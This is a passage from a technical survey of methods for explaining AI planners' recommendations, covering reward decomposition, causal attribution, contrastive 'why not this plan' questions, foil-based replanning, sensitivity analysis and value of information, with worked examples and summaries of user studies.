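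The researchers showed 37 computer science students five course recommendations each, three explained by the program and two by human advisers. The program's explanations therefore received 111 ratings. In 59 percent of these, students said they could understand the explanation without further information. In 76 percent they believed it was accurate, and in 71 percent they said it gave them extra information that helped them decide. Students who wanted more information mostly asked for the frequencies under other actions, or for how the program had arrived at its probabilities.

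Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine. In most of the other 17, the student's decision depended on something the model left out, such as their interests, career plans or how hard a course was. Khan and colleagues concluded that no explanation could have changed those students' minds. These cases are the useful ones for a system that lets users revise their requests, because the students had found out what to add. Researchers had already built POET, a tool for eliciting students' preferences, and Khan and colleagues thought their model could include the missing factors.

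The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The students may have learned something true about their chances of graduating, or they may have deferred to a program that presented its advice confidently but had no information about their interests. No group saw the recommendations without explanations, so nobody can tell how many students would have changed their minds anyway. When the researchers asked which explanation was most convincing, 57 percent chose the program's and the adviser's together, 32 percent the adviser's alone and 11 percent the program's alone. Several students asked why one pair of courses was better than another they preferred, and the researchers extended the program to show the same terms for both pairs.

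A sufficient explanation proves only that the choice is optimal given the model. In a later paper, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot justify the model's probabilities or rewards. They argue that experts don't need to check the principle of maximum expected utility each time, but do need to check the inputs to the calculation. On this view, a reviewer can use the terms in the explanation to find the inputs that mattered most.

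### Splitting the reward by type

Terms based on states show where a policy earns its rewards. To show what kinds of reward it earns, a program can keep a separate account for each kind. This is reward decomposition, which researchers have used mainly for systems that learn from rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the two equations behind it:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

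where c runs over the types of reward and Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Each Q_c counts only rewards of type c, so the separate accounts always add up to the total.

For the china, the types could be delivery and breakage:

| Plan | Delivery | Breakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive all of it unpacked | 7.0 | −30.0 | −23.0 |
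| Pack half and drive that | 5.7 | −5.0 | 0.7 |
| Leave it where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Packing half is better than driving everything unpacked because it saves 25 points of expected breakage and loses only 1.3 points on delivery. It is better than staying put because it gains 5.7 points on delivery and loses 5 on breakage. Unlike Khan's single term, these figures show the user what they are risking.

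In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues shorten such comparisons using essentially Klein's WHY rule, applied to expected future totals instead of scores for certain outcomes. They call the result a minimum sufficient explanation, but it differs from Khan's method, which has to show that the chosen action beats every rival at once.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this helps people who are not AI experts. In the experiment, 124 students watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it chose what to attack. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw bars for six types of expected reward, saliency maps (pictures showing which parts of the input most affected the program's values), or both. After 14 decisions, the students described how the program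 worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

Only students who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, students who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not. The bars also exposed a fault in the program, which had learned to predict large penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy and would not hit a friend later. Only eight students, a small share, noticed the fault, but all of them had seen the bars. This shows that a breakdown by type can help a user find a mistake in the values.

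In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged which types of reward more strongly influenced programs that drove on a highway or played Pacman. Reward decomposition improved their judgments in both settings. Adding a summary of the program's behaviour in selected situations did not improve them further overall, though it seemed to help on the highway when two types of reward were nearly equal.

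Knowing a program's values is useful to someone who wants to change them, but it may not show them what to change. The survey concludes that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them. For example, the phone call raises expected delivery from 4.9 to 5.4 and leaves breakage at −5. The decomposition correctly attributes the gain to delivery, but it omits the landlord.

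### Looking for causes throughout the model

To explain why a plan includes an action, a program may have to consider probabilities as well as rewards. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) use one framework for four kinds of reason: features of the current state, rewards, transition probabilities, and the future states the action may lead to. According to their review, most earlier methods for MDPs could use only one of these.

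Their framework treats the planner's calculation as a causal model, in which equations connect the inputs to the chosen action. An input is a cause if changing it would change the action, either alone or together with changes to other inputs that would not alter the action by themselves. In the basic definition, a cause that needs k other changes has a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), so a cause that can change the action alone has a responsibility of 1.

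One mover said that half a set of china was worth nothing, and the planner advised staying at home. Raising the value of half a load from 0 to 6 would reverse the advice, so that value has a responsibility of 1. Cutting the chance of breakage from 5 percent to 0 would not reverse it, because a safe trip that earns nothing only ties with staying. If half a load were worth 4, the advice would still be to stay, since 0.95 × 4 − 5 is negative, but removing the risk would then reverse it. The chance of breakage is therefore also a cause, with a responsibility of 1/2. A user who wants different advice can see that better packing won't help unless they also reconsider what half a load is worth.

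Nashed and colleagues' MeanRESP algorithm averages such scores over many alternative settings. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, so a faster version samples them. This version never labels something a cause that isn't one, though it can miss real causes. The list of causes also depends on how a cause is formally defined. When the researchers compared two definitions and a popular attribution method, the top-ranked causes differed by roughly 10 to 20 percent on average, and the researchers found no basic principle that favoured one version over the others.

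One of their test cases shows how this could help someone correct a specification. A robot could head for several goals or stop for repairs. When a repair lost the robot 1 point, the rewards for two of the goals were causes of its next move. When a repair earned it 2 points, the reward for one of those goals was no longer a cause, because the robot now planned to visit the repair station repeatedly and would never reach that goal. An owner who expected the goal to matter would have reason to check the reward for repairs.

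In another case the robot turned left, although six times in ten this led to a goal worth −50. It did so because the other four times led to a goal worth 80, while turning right would almost always have lost it 40. An explanation based on the most probable outcome would have made the choice look like a mistake.

None of these methods explains why a particular outcome occurred. If the packed china breaks, they can still justify the decision to drive, but they can't explain why the china broke.

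In one study, Nashed and colleagues then asked 189 participants to watch clips of a simulated car on a highway and rank seven explanations of its behavior by preference, four from the new causal framework and three from earlier methods. For each kind of reason that both could provide, participants preferred the causal version. An earlier method's explanation of a lane change might include only the fact that the car was in the left lane, while the causal version added that a collision was two seconds away and the right lane was empty.

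The kind of reason also affected the rankings. An earlier, non-causal method that cited the current state ranked above the new framework's explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. People seem to like hearing about the situation in front of them. This is a problem for a system meant to help users revise their requests, because the rewards are the part of the model that expresses what the user wants. A passenger has no reason to care about the rewards, but somebody who set the car's priorities might, and the study did not include such people.

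In a further study, 199 participants were told that they were either passengers or drivers who could take control, and rated single explanations. The two groups differed clearly only on explanations that referred to future states. Drivers were least likely to want to take over after an explanation based on the current state, and seemed most likely to after a reward-based one. The reward-based explanations may have alerted drivers to priorities they didn't share, or simply unsettled them. Both studies recorded what people preferred or felt but didn't test whether they understood the car.

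### Putting chances and visits into words

These explanations have to express uncertainty, and the obvious way is to use phrases such as "very likely". People broadly agree on how to order such phrases but differ on what each one means. Henrion and Druzdzel point out that the meaning also depends on context. Nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean different things by "uncommon", and "unlikely" suggests a different probability for an allergy to an antibiotic than for death during an operation. Their program therefore prints both the phrase and the probability, as in "very unlikely (p=0.08)", and lets users choose a scale or supply their own.

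Comparing probabilities in words needs particular care. Henrion and Druzdzel cite an experiment in which phrases such as "slightly more likely" matched the difference between two probabilities better than their ratio. By that standard, cutting the landlord's chance of leaving from 5 to 2 percent per period is a slight change, even though it makes the trip worth taking. A program could avoid the problem by stating the effect on the whole trip, which is that the door is open 94 times in 100 instead of 86.

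Khan's frequencies are harder to word. Graduating happens once or not at all, so "an 86 percent chance" would be more natural than "about 0.86 times". That rewording works if the policy can reach the state only once and the model doesn't discount the future. Neither condition holds in the handwashing model. One of its explanations justifies doing nothing partly because the system will then give no prompt "about 12.71 times". A caregiver who knew that the model covers 100 steps might conclude that the system would stay silent on only one step in eight.

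With a discount factor of 0.95, the 100 steps add up to only about 20 discounted visits, so 12.71 is nearly two-thirds of the possible total. Khan and colleagues suggest another way to read such figures, by imagining that the process has a 5 percent chance of stopping at each step. The explanation would be simpler for the caregiver if the program used discounted frequencies to select the reasons and then calculated ordinary counts or percentages for the text.

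### When the planner cannot see the state

So far the planner has always known where it stands. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it has only a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. After it takes action a and receives observation o, it updates its belief b:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the mover hears a clink from the packed box. If broken china clinks 90 percent of the time and intact china 20 percent of the time, the probability of breakage rises from 0.05 to 0.19. The planner might now recommend opening the box. This neither moves nor protects any china, so the reason for it is what the mover would learn.

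An explanation then has to justify the belief as well as the action. Henrion and Druzdzel's other method, qualitative belief propagation, does this by following the effect of a piece of evidence from one event to the next. Suppose Harry, still sneezing, notices paw prints and then hears a dog bark. The bark points to a dog, which accounts for the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely. That makes an allergy less likely too, and a cold a better explanation for the sneezing. Each step is easy to check, but the chain gives only the direction of the change, not its size. The method as they describe it also requires every variable to have just two values and no two variables to be linked by more than one path.

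Explanations based on visit frequencies don't carry over easily to POMDPs, where states are not observed directly. Khan and colleagues left POMDPs to future work because it was not obvious how an explanation could refer to visits to such states. The handwashing system was originally a POMDP, and they turned it into an MDP by assuming that it could observe every state. Their sample explanation gives the expected frequency of reaching clean, dry hands, but doesn't include how certain the system is that the hands are wet now.

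A method that Wang and colleagues published in 2016 reports the probabilities the planner assigns to different events or states. It came last of the seven methods in the ranking study by Nashed and colleagues, who cite research showing that people are poor at using probabilities. However, they had adapted the method to a highway model in which the planner always had the exact state, so the participants had little reason to care about its level of certainty.

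## Answering "why not the plan I had in mind?"

Several students who tried Khan's course adviser asked why it had recommended one pair of courses when they preferred another. This is a contrastive question, of the form "why this plan rather than that one?", and the alternative the student had in mind is its foil. Dissatisfied users usually have a foil because they expected a different plan, even if only one without a particular step.

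The foil determines what counts as an answer. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. A mover's question "why pack half?" is similarly ambiguous, because the answer depends on whether they were thinking of driving everything unpacked or of staying at home.

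### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues paid 15 people with no background in planning to watch animations of three plans. A family crossed a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants replayed each animation and wrote down questions until they ran out, which produced 168 questions. The researchers sorted them by the foil:

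| Form of the question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why is this action missing, rather than included? | 17 |
| Why does this action happen at this time, rather than another? | 14 |
| Why are these actions in this order, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

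About 90 percent of the questions were therefore contrastive, but this figure depends partly on how the researchers interpreted them. When a participant asked only why an action was in the plan, the researchers took the question to be comparing the plan with one that lacked the action. The 35 questions that named a replacement are better evidence that people had an alternative in mind. For example, one participant asked why the son had changed places with the fisherman in the boat, when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

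The participants also knew the rules of each task, and for two of the animations the researchers told them to ask only about decisions in the plan. People ask different questions when they know less. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people assessing a program that played StarCraft, a game that hides much of what is going on, in which over 70 percent of the questions began with "what". Similarly, when engineers automated drilling with a planner, its users first asked about the model, and questioned particular actions only once they understood and trusted it.

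### Turning the question into a planning problem

To answer a contrastive question, a program can find out what would happen if the user had their way. Krarup and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. The user asks a question, such as why an action is missing from the plan.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint, in this case that the action must occur.
3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem.
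4. The planner solves this restricted problem.
5. The program shows the new plan beside the original and highlights the differences.

The user can then ask about either plan, which adds further constraints, or go back and try a different one. They only need to supply part of a plan, because the planner fills in the rest.

An ordinary planner can solve the restricted problem because the program writes the constraint into the problem description. To force an action into the plan, the program defines a new fact, "this action has been done", makes it an effect of the action, and adds it to the goal.

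In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to store two pallets. Tom prepares the shelves while Jerry carries both pallets, and the plan takes 20.0 units of time. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. With that action added to the goal, the planner produces a plan that takes 23.5 units. The new plan is slower because only one robot can be at a shelf at a time, so Jerry has to wait nearby with the first pallet for 11 units while Tom fetches the second. The program highlights the actions that differ, but the user has to work out the cause from the timings.

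Twenty volunteers tried the system on this plan. Ten saw the highlighted comparison, and ten saw the two plans side by side without highlighting. On a five-point scale of satisfaction with the explanations, the median rating was 4 with highlighting and 3 without. Some participants still wanted reasons, and one expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". The researchers measured participants' satisfaction but did not test their understanding.

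### When the foil is worse, impossible or better

*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), a later study by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, includes a delivery problem that shows how the answers can differ. A driver must take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The drive takes 10 minutes from the depot to the grocer, 15 from the grocer to the butcher, and 20 from the depot to the butcher over a bridge that only small trucks can cross. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. The planner chooses a small refrigerated truck, and the user asks about two others.

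| Truck | Best route | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Small, refrigerated (the planner's choice) | Grocer, then butcher | 25 minutes |
| Small, unrefrigerated | Over the bridge to the butcher, then grocer | 35 minutes |
| Large, unrefrigerated | None | – |

The small unrefrigerated truck is possible but worse, so the explanation states the extra 10 minutes and the reason for them. If a user still prefers that truck, perhaps because it is cheaper to hire, the model is missing one of the user's preferences.

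The large truck is impossible because it cannot cross the bridge and the meat would spoil on the other route. In a bigger problem, the planner may run out of time before establishing whether a plan exists. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 restricted problems and gave the planner three minutes for most of them and six for the hardest, but it failed to solve 86. The researchers had already replaced any problem that was provably unsolvable, so these failures did not show that the foil was impossible. The planner failed most often on questions that removed an action from the plan, with 30 failures in 120. After such a failure, the program should tell the user only that it found no plan in the time allowed.

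The foil can also turn out to be better than the original plan. If the planner had stopped searching early and proposed the 35-minute trip, a question about the refrigerated truck would have produced a plan that was 10 minutes shorter. Every plan for the restricted problem is also a plan for the original one, so a foil that scores better on the planner's own measure always means that the first search missed a better plan. Better foils were common on the harder problems, even though the questions were random. In one case, a restriction cut the length of the plan from 256 to 171, probably because it excluded a part of the search space that had steered the planner toward the longer plan.

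A planner that guarantees the best plan for its model never returns a plan that the model rates below the one the user had in mind (the foil). If the user still thinks the foil is better, either the model is wrong or the user has misjudged the foil.

### Choosing the foil for the user

Some users feel that a plan is wrong but cannot name a better one, especially when the plan is a policy that balances several objectives. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe a program that picks the foils itself. Their example is a robot that crosses a building and tries to keep down its travel time, its collisions and its intrusion into private areas. The planner minimises the total expected cost, where the cost of taking action a in state s is

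C(s, a) = Σ kᵢ QAᵢ(s, a).

QAᵢ is the expected amount of quality i, such as minutes or collisions, and kᵢ is its weight.

For each objective, the program looks for a policy that does better on it than the recommended one. It solves the MDP again with a limit on that objective's expected total, giving the objective a small weight and leaving the other weights unchanged. The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on one. A limit just below the current value might produce almost the same policy, so the designer asks for a larger improvement and lets the program fall short of it at a penalty.

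The explanation then gives the gains and losses of each alternative. For example, the robot could arrive 5 minutes sooner, but with 0.4 more expected collisions, and it judged that the time saved was not worth the extra collisions. The explanation also identifies any objective whose value is already the best possible. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the program counts the places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive.

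The mover whose planner recommends packing half the china would see two alternatives, provided the model includes a second trip. Two packed trips would move all the china but raise the chance of breakage from 5 to almost 10 percent. Staying at home would remove the risk but move nothing. The unpacked trip would not appear, because two packed trips are more likely to deliver everything and less likely to break anything. A mover who hates driving twice would have to ask about the unpacked trip, because the model leaves out that objective.

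Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether these contrasts help people notice that a plan does not suit them. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios it was, and in the others the robot had planned with different priorities. A control group of 49 people saw the route with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Another 50 people also saw one to three alternatives, with the gains and losses of each.

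Each person judged three routes, which gave 297 answers. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high for people who saw the alternatives, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The difference in probabilities is less dramatic. For a typical participant and question, the researchers' statistical model implies these chances of a correct answer:

| | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
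|---|---|---|
| The robot's priorities match the person's | 68% | 89% |
| The robot's priorities differ | 44% | 75% |

Without alternatives, people who should have objected to the route usually didn't. They were also about as confident as people whose priorities matched the robot's.

Some of the improvement may have come simply from giving participants other routes whose costs they could work out. Someone who sees a cheaper route can reject the robot's choice without understanding its priorities. That would still help a user who wants a better plan, but the researchers gave participants exact prices for things like a minute or an intrusion, and real users rarely know what these are worth to them.

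### Reading a foil as a wish

A foil can also reveal a preference that the user never stated. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a planning assistant that first explains why a foil will not work and then uses it to suggest other plans. In its example, a fire chief is planning how to put out a fire. The assistant's plan sends small fire engines and has the chief address the media. The chief's foil keeps both actions and adds sending big engines and posting the news on social media. According to the assistant's model, only one kind of engine can go, and a post rules out a separate address because the media will already have the news.

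RADAR-X looks for the smallest set of facts that would show the chief that the foil is impossible. To do this, it must already have an accurate model of the chief's beliefs, which would be hard to get in practice. Here one fact is enough, so the program explains only that the post rules out the address. The chief might then drop the address, ask again for both kinds of engine, and run into the conflict that the explanation left out.

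The assistant can suggest a revised plan in three ways. First, it can find the closest plan by adding a penalty for each action in the foil that the plan drops. In the example, the closest plan keeps the small engines and the media address, which the chief already had, so it includes nothing the chief wanted to add. Second, the assistant can show each group of conflicting actions and ask the chief to remove one action from each. Third, it can list the largest possible combinations, of which there are four when two pairs conflict, and let the chief choose. The last two methods both took about 30 seconds on this foil, and the number of subsets to consider doubles with each action the user adds.

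However, a user may want an action in a foil only as a means to an end. The chief probably wanted to address the media to inform the public, and may lose interest on learning that the post will do that. Krarup and colleagues assume that a program cannot know whether a question comes from confusion, doubt or curiosity. A wrong guess does little harm while the constraint applies to only one question, but would do more if the program changed the model permanently.

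Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether people ask about their own foils. They had 35 students choose a plan for a delivery problem, then showed them a different plan that looked invalid because the researchers had withheld some facts. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the program had not suggested their plan, and 20 asked why it had chosen its own plan over all others. Most therefore asked the general question, even though they had just chosen a plan they could have used as a foil. The researchers expect experts with a stake in the result to ask about their own plans more often, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

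### How much detail to show

The students who asked about their own plan received one missing fact at first and another if they wanted it, while those who asked the general question received both at once. Of the students who took the facts one at a time, 83 percent eventually accepted the program's plan, compared with 42 percent of those who got them together. The groups were small, and students were grouped by the question they chose to ask, so this is only a hint that people cope better with less information at a time.

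People certainly leave a lot out of their own explanations. In the 2026 study, Krarup and colleagues gave 20 people the delivery problem and three others, and asked them to explain why a restricted plan was worse or impossible. A typical answer was that the meat would spoil, so the unrefrigerated truck had to visit the butcher first. The researchers matched each reason to an abstraction, which is a version of the problem without the condition that the person mentioned. If the two plans become equally good once the condition is gone, the condition caused the difference. They measured this with two quantities:

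convergence = 1 − D(π′, π′ᶜ) / D(π, πᶜ) and perturbation = D(π, π′) / M(π).

Here π is the original plan and πᶜ is the plan under the user's restriction. Plans marked with a prime are for the simplified problem. M is a plan's cost, and D is the difference in cost between two plans.

If meat never spoiled, both small trucks would take the 25-minute route. The difference would fall from 10 minutes to 0, a convergence of 1, and the original plan would stay the same, a perturbation of 0. If instead crossing the bridge took no time, either truck could drop off the meat, return to the depot and reach the grocer after 10 minutes of driving. The difference would again fall to 0, but the original plan would shorten from 25 minutes to 10, a perturbation of 0.6. Spoilage is the better explanation because removing it affects only the plan the user asked about.

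The researchers found abstractions in 94 percent of the 160 explanations, but they counted almost any condition or duration a person mentioned, including the longer driving time itself. Their other results are more useful to a designer. Of the 265 reasons people gave, 60 percent accounted for the whole difference, and 80 percent of those left the cost of the original plan unchanged. Another 48 were irrelevant. For example, some people blamed a satellite's delay on the time needed to switch on a second instrument, although the satellite could do that while doing something else. A program can imitate the form of these explanations and still check each reason by removing it and planning again.

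Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025), explain plans with uncertain outcomes by simplifying the model behind them. Their example is a robot chef that cannot bake a cake because it has no whisk. The robot's full model covers its movements and the chance that mixing fails, but the user needs to know only that making batter requires a whisk. Their program reaches this answer by ignoring irrelevant facts, treating uncertain actions as if the robot could choose their outcomes, focusing on a subgoal that every successful plan must reach, and removing actions the robot can never use.

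Each of these changes can only make the task look easier or leave it unchanged, so if the foil fails in the simplified model, it must also fail in the full one. For the mover who has no use for half a set of china, even a packed trip without risk would be no better than staying at home, so the explanation can leave out the risk. But the simplified model could not show how much worse the trip is, because the whole loss comes from that risk.

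In an experiment with 180 recruits, Sreedharan and colleagues compared six versions of an explanation of why a journey to catch a flight could not take under an hour. Participants then had to work out how to speed up the journey. Among those who finished in time and passed a reading check, 22 of 27 found a correct answer with the fully simplified model and 18 of 21 with the complete one, so simplification did not clearly improve accuracy. People who answered correctly were faster with the simplified model, averaging 238 seconds compared with 394 for the complete one. Even so, 90 percent of readers were satisfied with the complete model and 85 percent with the simplified one.

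Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) found a similar conflict between speed and how people felt about an explanation in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*. Their program explains a robot's route only at critical states, where the best and worst actions lead to very different results. At one square on their map, for example, the expected number of steps left to the destination is 5.7 after going east and 9.7 after going south. When 100 people rated several kinds of explanation, limiting the explanations to critical states saved time but lowered people's ratings of their own understanding. Giving a reason for a step, such as that it led to the shortest route, raised those ratings.

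### Vague foils and misleading contrasts

A planner can answer a question correctly without addressing what the user wanted to know. If the warehouse user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the planner returns a plan in which Tom prepares shelf 4 for no purpose and then carries on as before, because the constraint requires the action to occur but not to be useful. Krarup and colleagues describe a way to get closer to plans that need the suggested action, but they do not guarantee such a plan for every question.

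The mover's "why not take all of it?" also has more than one reading. If everything must go in one trip, the best plan is to drive it all unpacked, which scores −23. If a second trip is allowed, two packed trips score about −0.7, so the foil loses to packing half by less than 1.5 points rather than nearly 24. A planner whose model includes both readings will choose the more favourable one, but the user may not notice if that isn't the one they meant. Showing both plans would make the ambiguity obvious.

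Answers usually come quickly, at least for problems the size of those that Krarup and colleagues tested. The median extra planning time for a single question was under four seconds on every problem. When they added as many as twelve random restrictions one after another, 20 of 30 problems remained solvable within five minutes. Usually one restriction caused most of the loss in the plan's quality, and later ones rarely reversed it. A user who keeps adding restrictions may therefore blame the latest one for a loss in quality that an earlier one caused, unless they also try each restriction alone.

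A precise and correct comparison between two plans can still give the wrong impression of the whole decision. A mover who asks only about driving everything unpacked in one trip learns that packing half is much better, and may conclude that the recommendation is safe. They would have to ask about staying at home to learn how close it comes to the recommended plan.

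## Showing what the recommendation depends on

A planner can work out how far each input would have to change before the advice changed, without waiting for the mover to ask about staying at home. This is the purpose of sensitivity analysis. Users who want a different plan need this information because many revisions have no effect. The planner still recommends packing half if the mover raises the value of a full load from 10 to 20, but it recommends staying at home if they lower the value of half a load from 6 to 5.

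Henrion and colleagues recommend asking whether an input could change the recommended decision, not just the model's predictions. Many inputs fail this stricter test, so the analyst can ignore them. The test also shows how precise an input needs to be. If the advice is the same at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, someone who is unsure which is right doesn't need to choose between them.

### Break-even values

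A break-even value is the point at which two plans have the same expected utility. Let p be the chance that packed china breaks, h the value of half a load and b the value of broken china. Packing half and driving is then worth (1 − p)h + pb, and staying put is worth 0. Changing one input at a time and leaving the others as they were gives three break-even values:

- 6(1 − p) − 100p = 0, so p = 6/106, or about 5.7 percent
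- 0.95 × 6 + 0.05b = 0, so b = −114
- 0.95h − 5 = 0, so h is about 5.3

Comparing packing half with driving everything unpacked gives further limits.

| Input | Value in the model | Packing half is best if the input is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that packed china breaks | 5% | below 5.7% |
| Value of half a load | 6 | above 5.3 |
| Value of broken china | −100 | between −114 and −5.2 |
| Chance that unpacked china breaks | 30% | above 8.5% |
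| Value of a full load | 10 | below 44 |

The value of broken china has two limits because a mover who hardly minded breakage should drive everything unpacked. The mover had wondered whether a broken plate is really ten times as bad as a successful move is good. The table shows that packing half would still be best if a broken plate were only as bad as a successful move is good, with breakage at −10.

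That answer holds only for the plans the planner compared. If the model also includes making two packed trips, that plan is better than packing half once breakage is rated no worse than −70. A mover who rates breakage at −50 should therefore make two packed trips, although the table still lists packing half as the best plan. When a user adds an action to the model, the program has to recalculate the thresholds.

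A limit of −114 will mean nothing to most people. Henrion and colleagues phrase limits like this as questions about the decision, such as how probable heart disease must be for surgery to be worthwhile. The breakage limit could be written as "Pack half if you expect china to break on fewer than one trip in 18; the plan assumes one in 20."

Limits on utilities are harder to put into words, but a program can go back to the gambles that define them. To check the utility of moving half a load, it could ask whether the mover would rather move half the china for certain or take a 53 percent chance of moving all of it and otherwise move nothing. A mover who prefers the certain half load should pack. To check the utility of breakage, it could ask whether they would accept an 8 percent chance of broken china in order to move the whole set. If they would, packing half is better than staying put.

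Putting the question this way also shows how close the decision is. A value of −100 means that the mover would accept a risk of up to about 9 percent. Changing the value to −114 changes that limit by one percentage point, and few people know their own attitude to risk that precisely.

### Inputs that change together

Each limit in the table holds only if every other input is exactly right. Suppose that packed china breaks 5.5 percent of the time and half a load is worth 5.6. Either change alone is within its limit and would not alter the advice. Together they reduce the value of packing half to 0.945 × 5.6 − 5.5, or about −0.2, so the mover should stay at home.

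If breakage has a value of −100, packing half a load is better than staying put when h, the value of half a load, is greater than 100p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of breakage. So h must be more than 4.2 if the chance of breakage is 4 percent, and more than 6.4 if it is 6 percent. A program could show the mover this curve, or two or three points on it.

Inputs often change together because they share a cause. For example, a rougher road makes both packed and unpacked china more likely to break. Changes can also offset each other. If the mover wraps fewer plates more thickly, the load is worth less but is also less likely to break, so a warning about either change alone would be misleading.

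Varying one input at a time is nevertheless the most popular method in the modelling literature, according to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. An account of that paper in UABDivulga, a science magazine of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, reports that with ten inputs this method leaves 99.75 percent of the possible combinations unexplored. If the ranges of the inputs form the sides of a cube, changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the ball that just touches the cube's faces. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79 percent of a square, but with ten it fills only 0.25 percent of the cube. The rest lies towards the corners, where several inputs are far from their usual values at once.

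That figure counts every combination equally, however probable it is. If most errors are small, the corners matter less than their volume suggests. Tarantola and Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, still make a good case for varying inputs together, particularly in planning models, which multiply probabilities by utilities.

For some models, a program can calculate the whole boundary instead of sampling it. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) does this for processes that resemble an MDP with the policy already fixed. Its example tests whether a treatment is cost-effective for a patient who can be healthy, sick or dead. Testing values on a grid showed only that the answer changed somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, while the exact method placed the boundary very close to 0.7. The paper also varies eight inputs at once. Put simply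 for a policymaker, the result is that if being healthy is worth enough, the treatment is cost-effective whatever value they give to being sick. A user who is sure of one value but unsure of another can act on a statement like that.

### What it is worth paying to find out

A nearby threshold does not necessarily justify more research. To decide whether to investigate an uncertain quantity, the mover needs to know how much the research could improve their decision. Henrion and colleagues define the expected value of perfect information as the increase in expected value from learning the quantity's true value before deciding.

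Suppose the mover could learn before leaving whether the packed china would break. Ninety-five times in 100, they would learn that it was safe, drive, and gain 6 points. The other five times, they would stay at home and get 0. The expected utility with this information is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7, compared with 0.7 without it. The information is worth at most 5 points, nearly as much as moving half the china.

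A test that also covered unpacked china would be worth more. If packed china survives every trip that unpacked china would survive, the mover could drive everything 70 percent of the time, take the packed half 25 percent of the time and stay at home the other 5 percent. That gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 8.5, so the information would be worth up to 7.8 points.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a short trial drive gives a warning for 80 percent of the boxes that would break, but also for 10 percent of those that wouldn't. If the mover stays at home after a warning and drives otherwise, the expected utility is 0.855 × 6 − 0.01 × 100 = 4.13. The trial is then worth about 3.4 points, and the mover should do it if they value the time and petrol it takes at less than that.

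Learning the general rate of breakage is much less useful. If the true rate is equally likely to be 4 or 6 percent, a mover who knew the rate would drive at 4 percent, which is worth 1.76 points, and stay at home at 6 percent, which is worth 0. The average is 0.88, only 0.18 more than the mover can expect without knowing. The advice is very sensitive to this rate, but the mover loses little by getting it slightly wrong because the two plans are worth almost the same near the threshold. An explanation that includes only the threshold could lead the mover to look for breakage statistics when a trial drive would help far more.

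### Goals that cannot all be met

These calculations all require utilities, but many users will not put a number on a broken plate or a missed sports match. They would rather list what they want, and sometimes no plan can provide all of it.

A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, although for every smaller subset there is a plan that meets it. Suppose the mover wants to move all the china, keep the chance of breakage to 10 percent or less, and make only one trip. Packing all the china and making two trips meets the first two goals, with a 9.75 percent chance of breakage. Moving all of it unpacked in one trip meets the first and third, and packing half and moving only that half in one trip meets the second and third. No plan meets all three, so they form a minimal conflict, and dropping any one of them resolves it. If the mover lowered the acceptable risk to 5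 percent, no plan could meet that limit and move all the china, regardless of the number of trips.

Rebecca Eifler, Jörg Hoffmann and their colleagues built a planning tool around this idea. A plan property in their system is anything that is either true or false of a plan, such as delivering a package or avoiding a road. The user chooses which properties to enforce, and the planner looks for a plan that has them all. The program has already computed every minimal conflict among the properties, so it can answer three kinds of question:

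- If the user asks why a plan lacks a property that the planner could add, the program replies that the user can have it as well.
- If adding the property would require giving something up, the program finds the conflicts in which the plan already has all the other properties, and lists those others.
- If no plan exists, the program lists the conflicts among the enforced properties.

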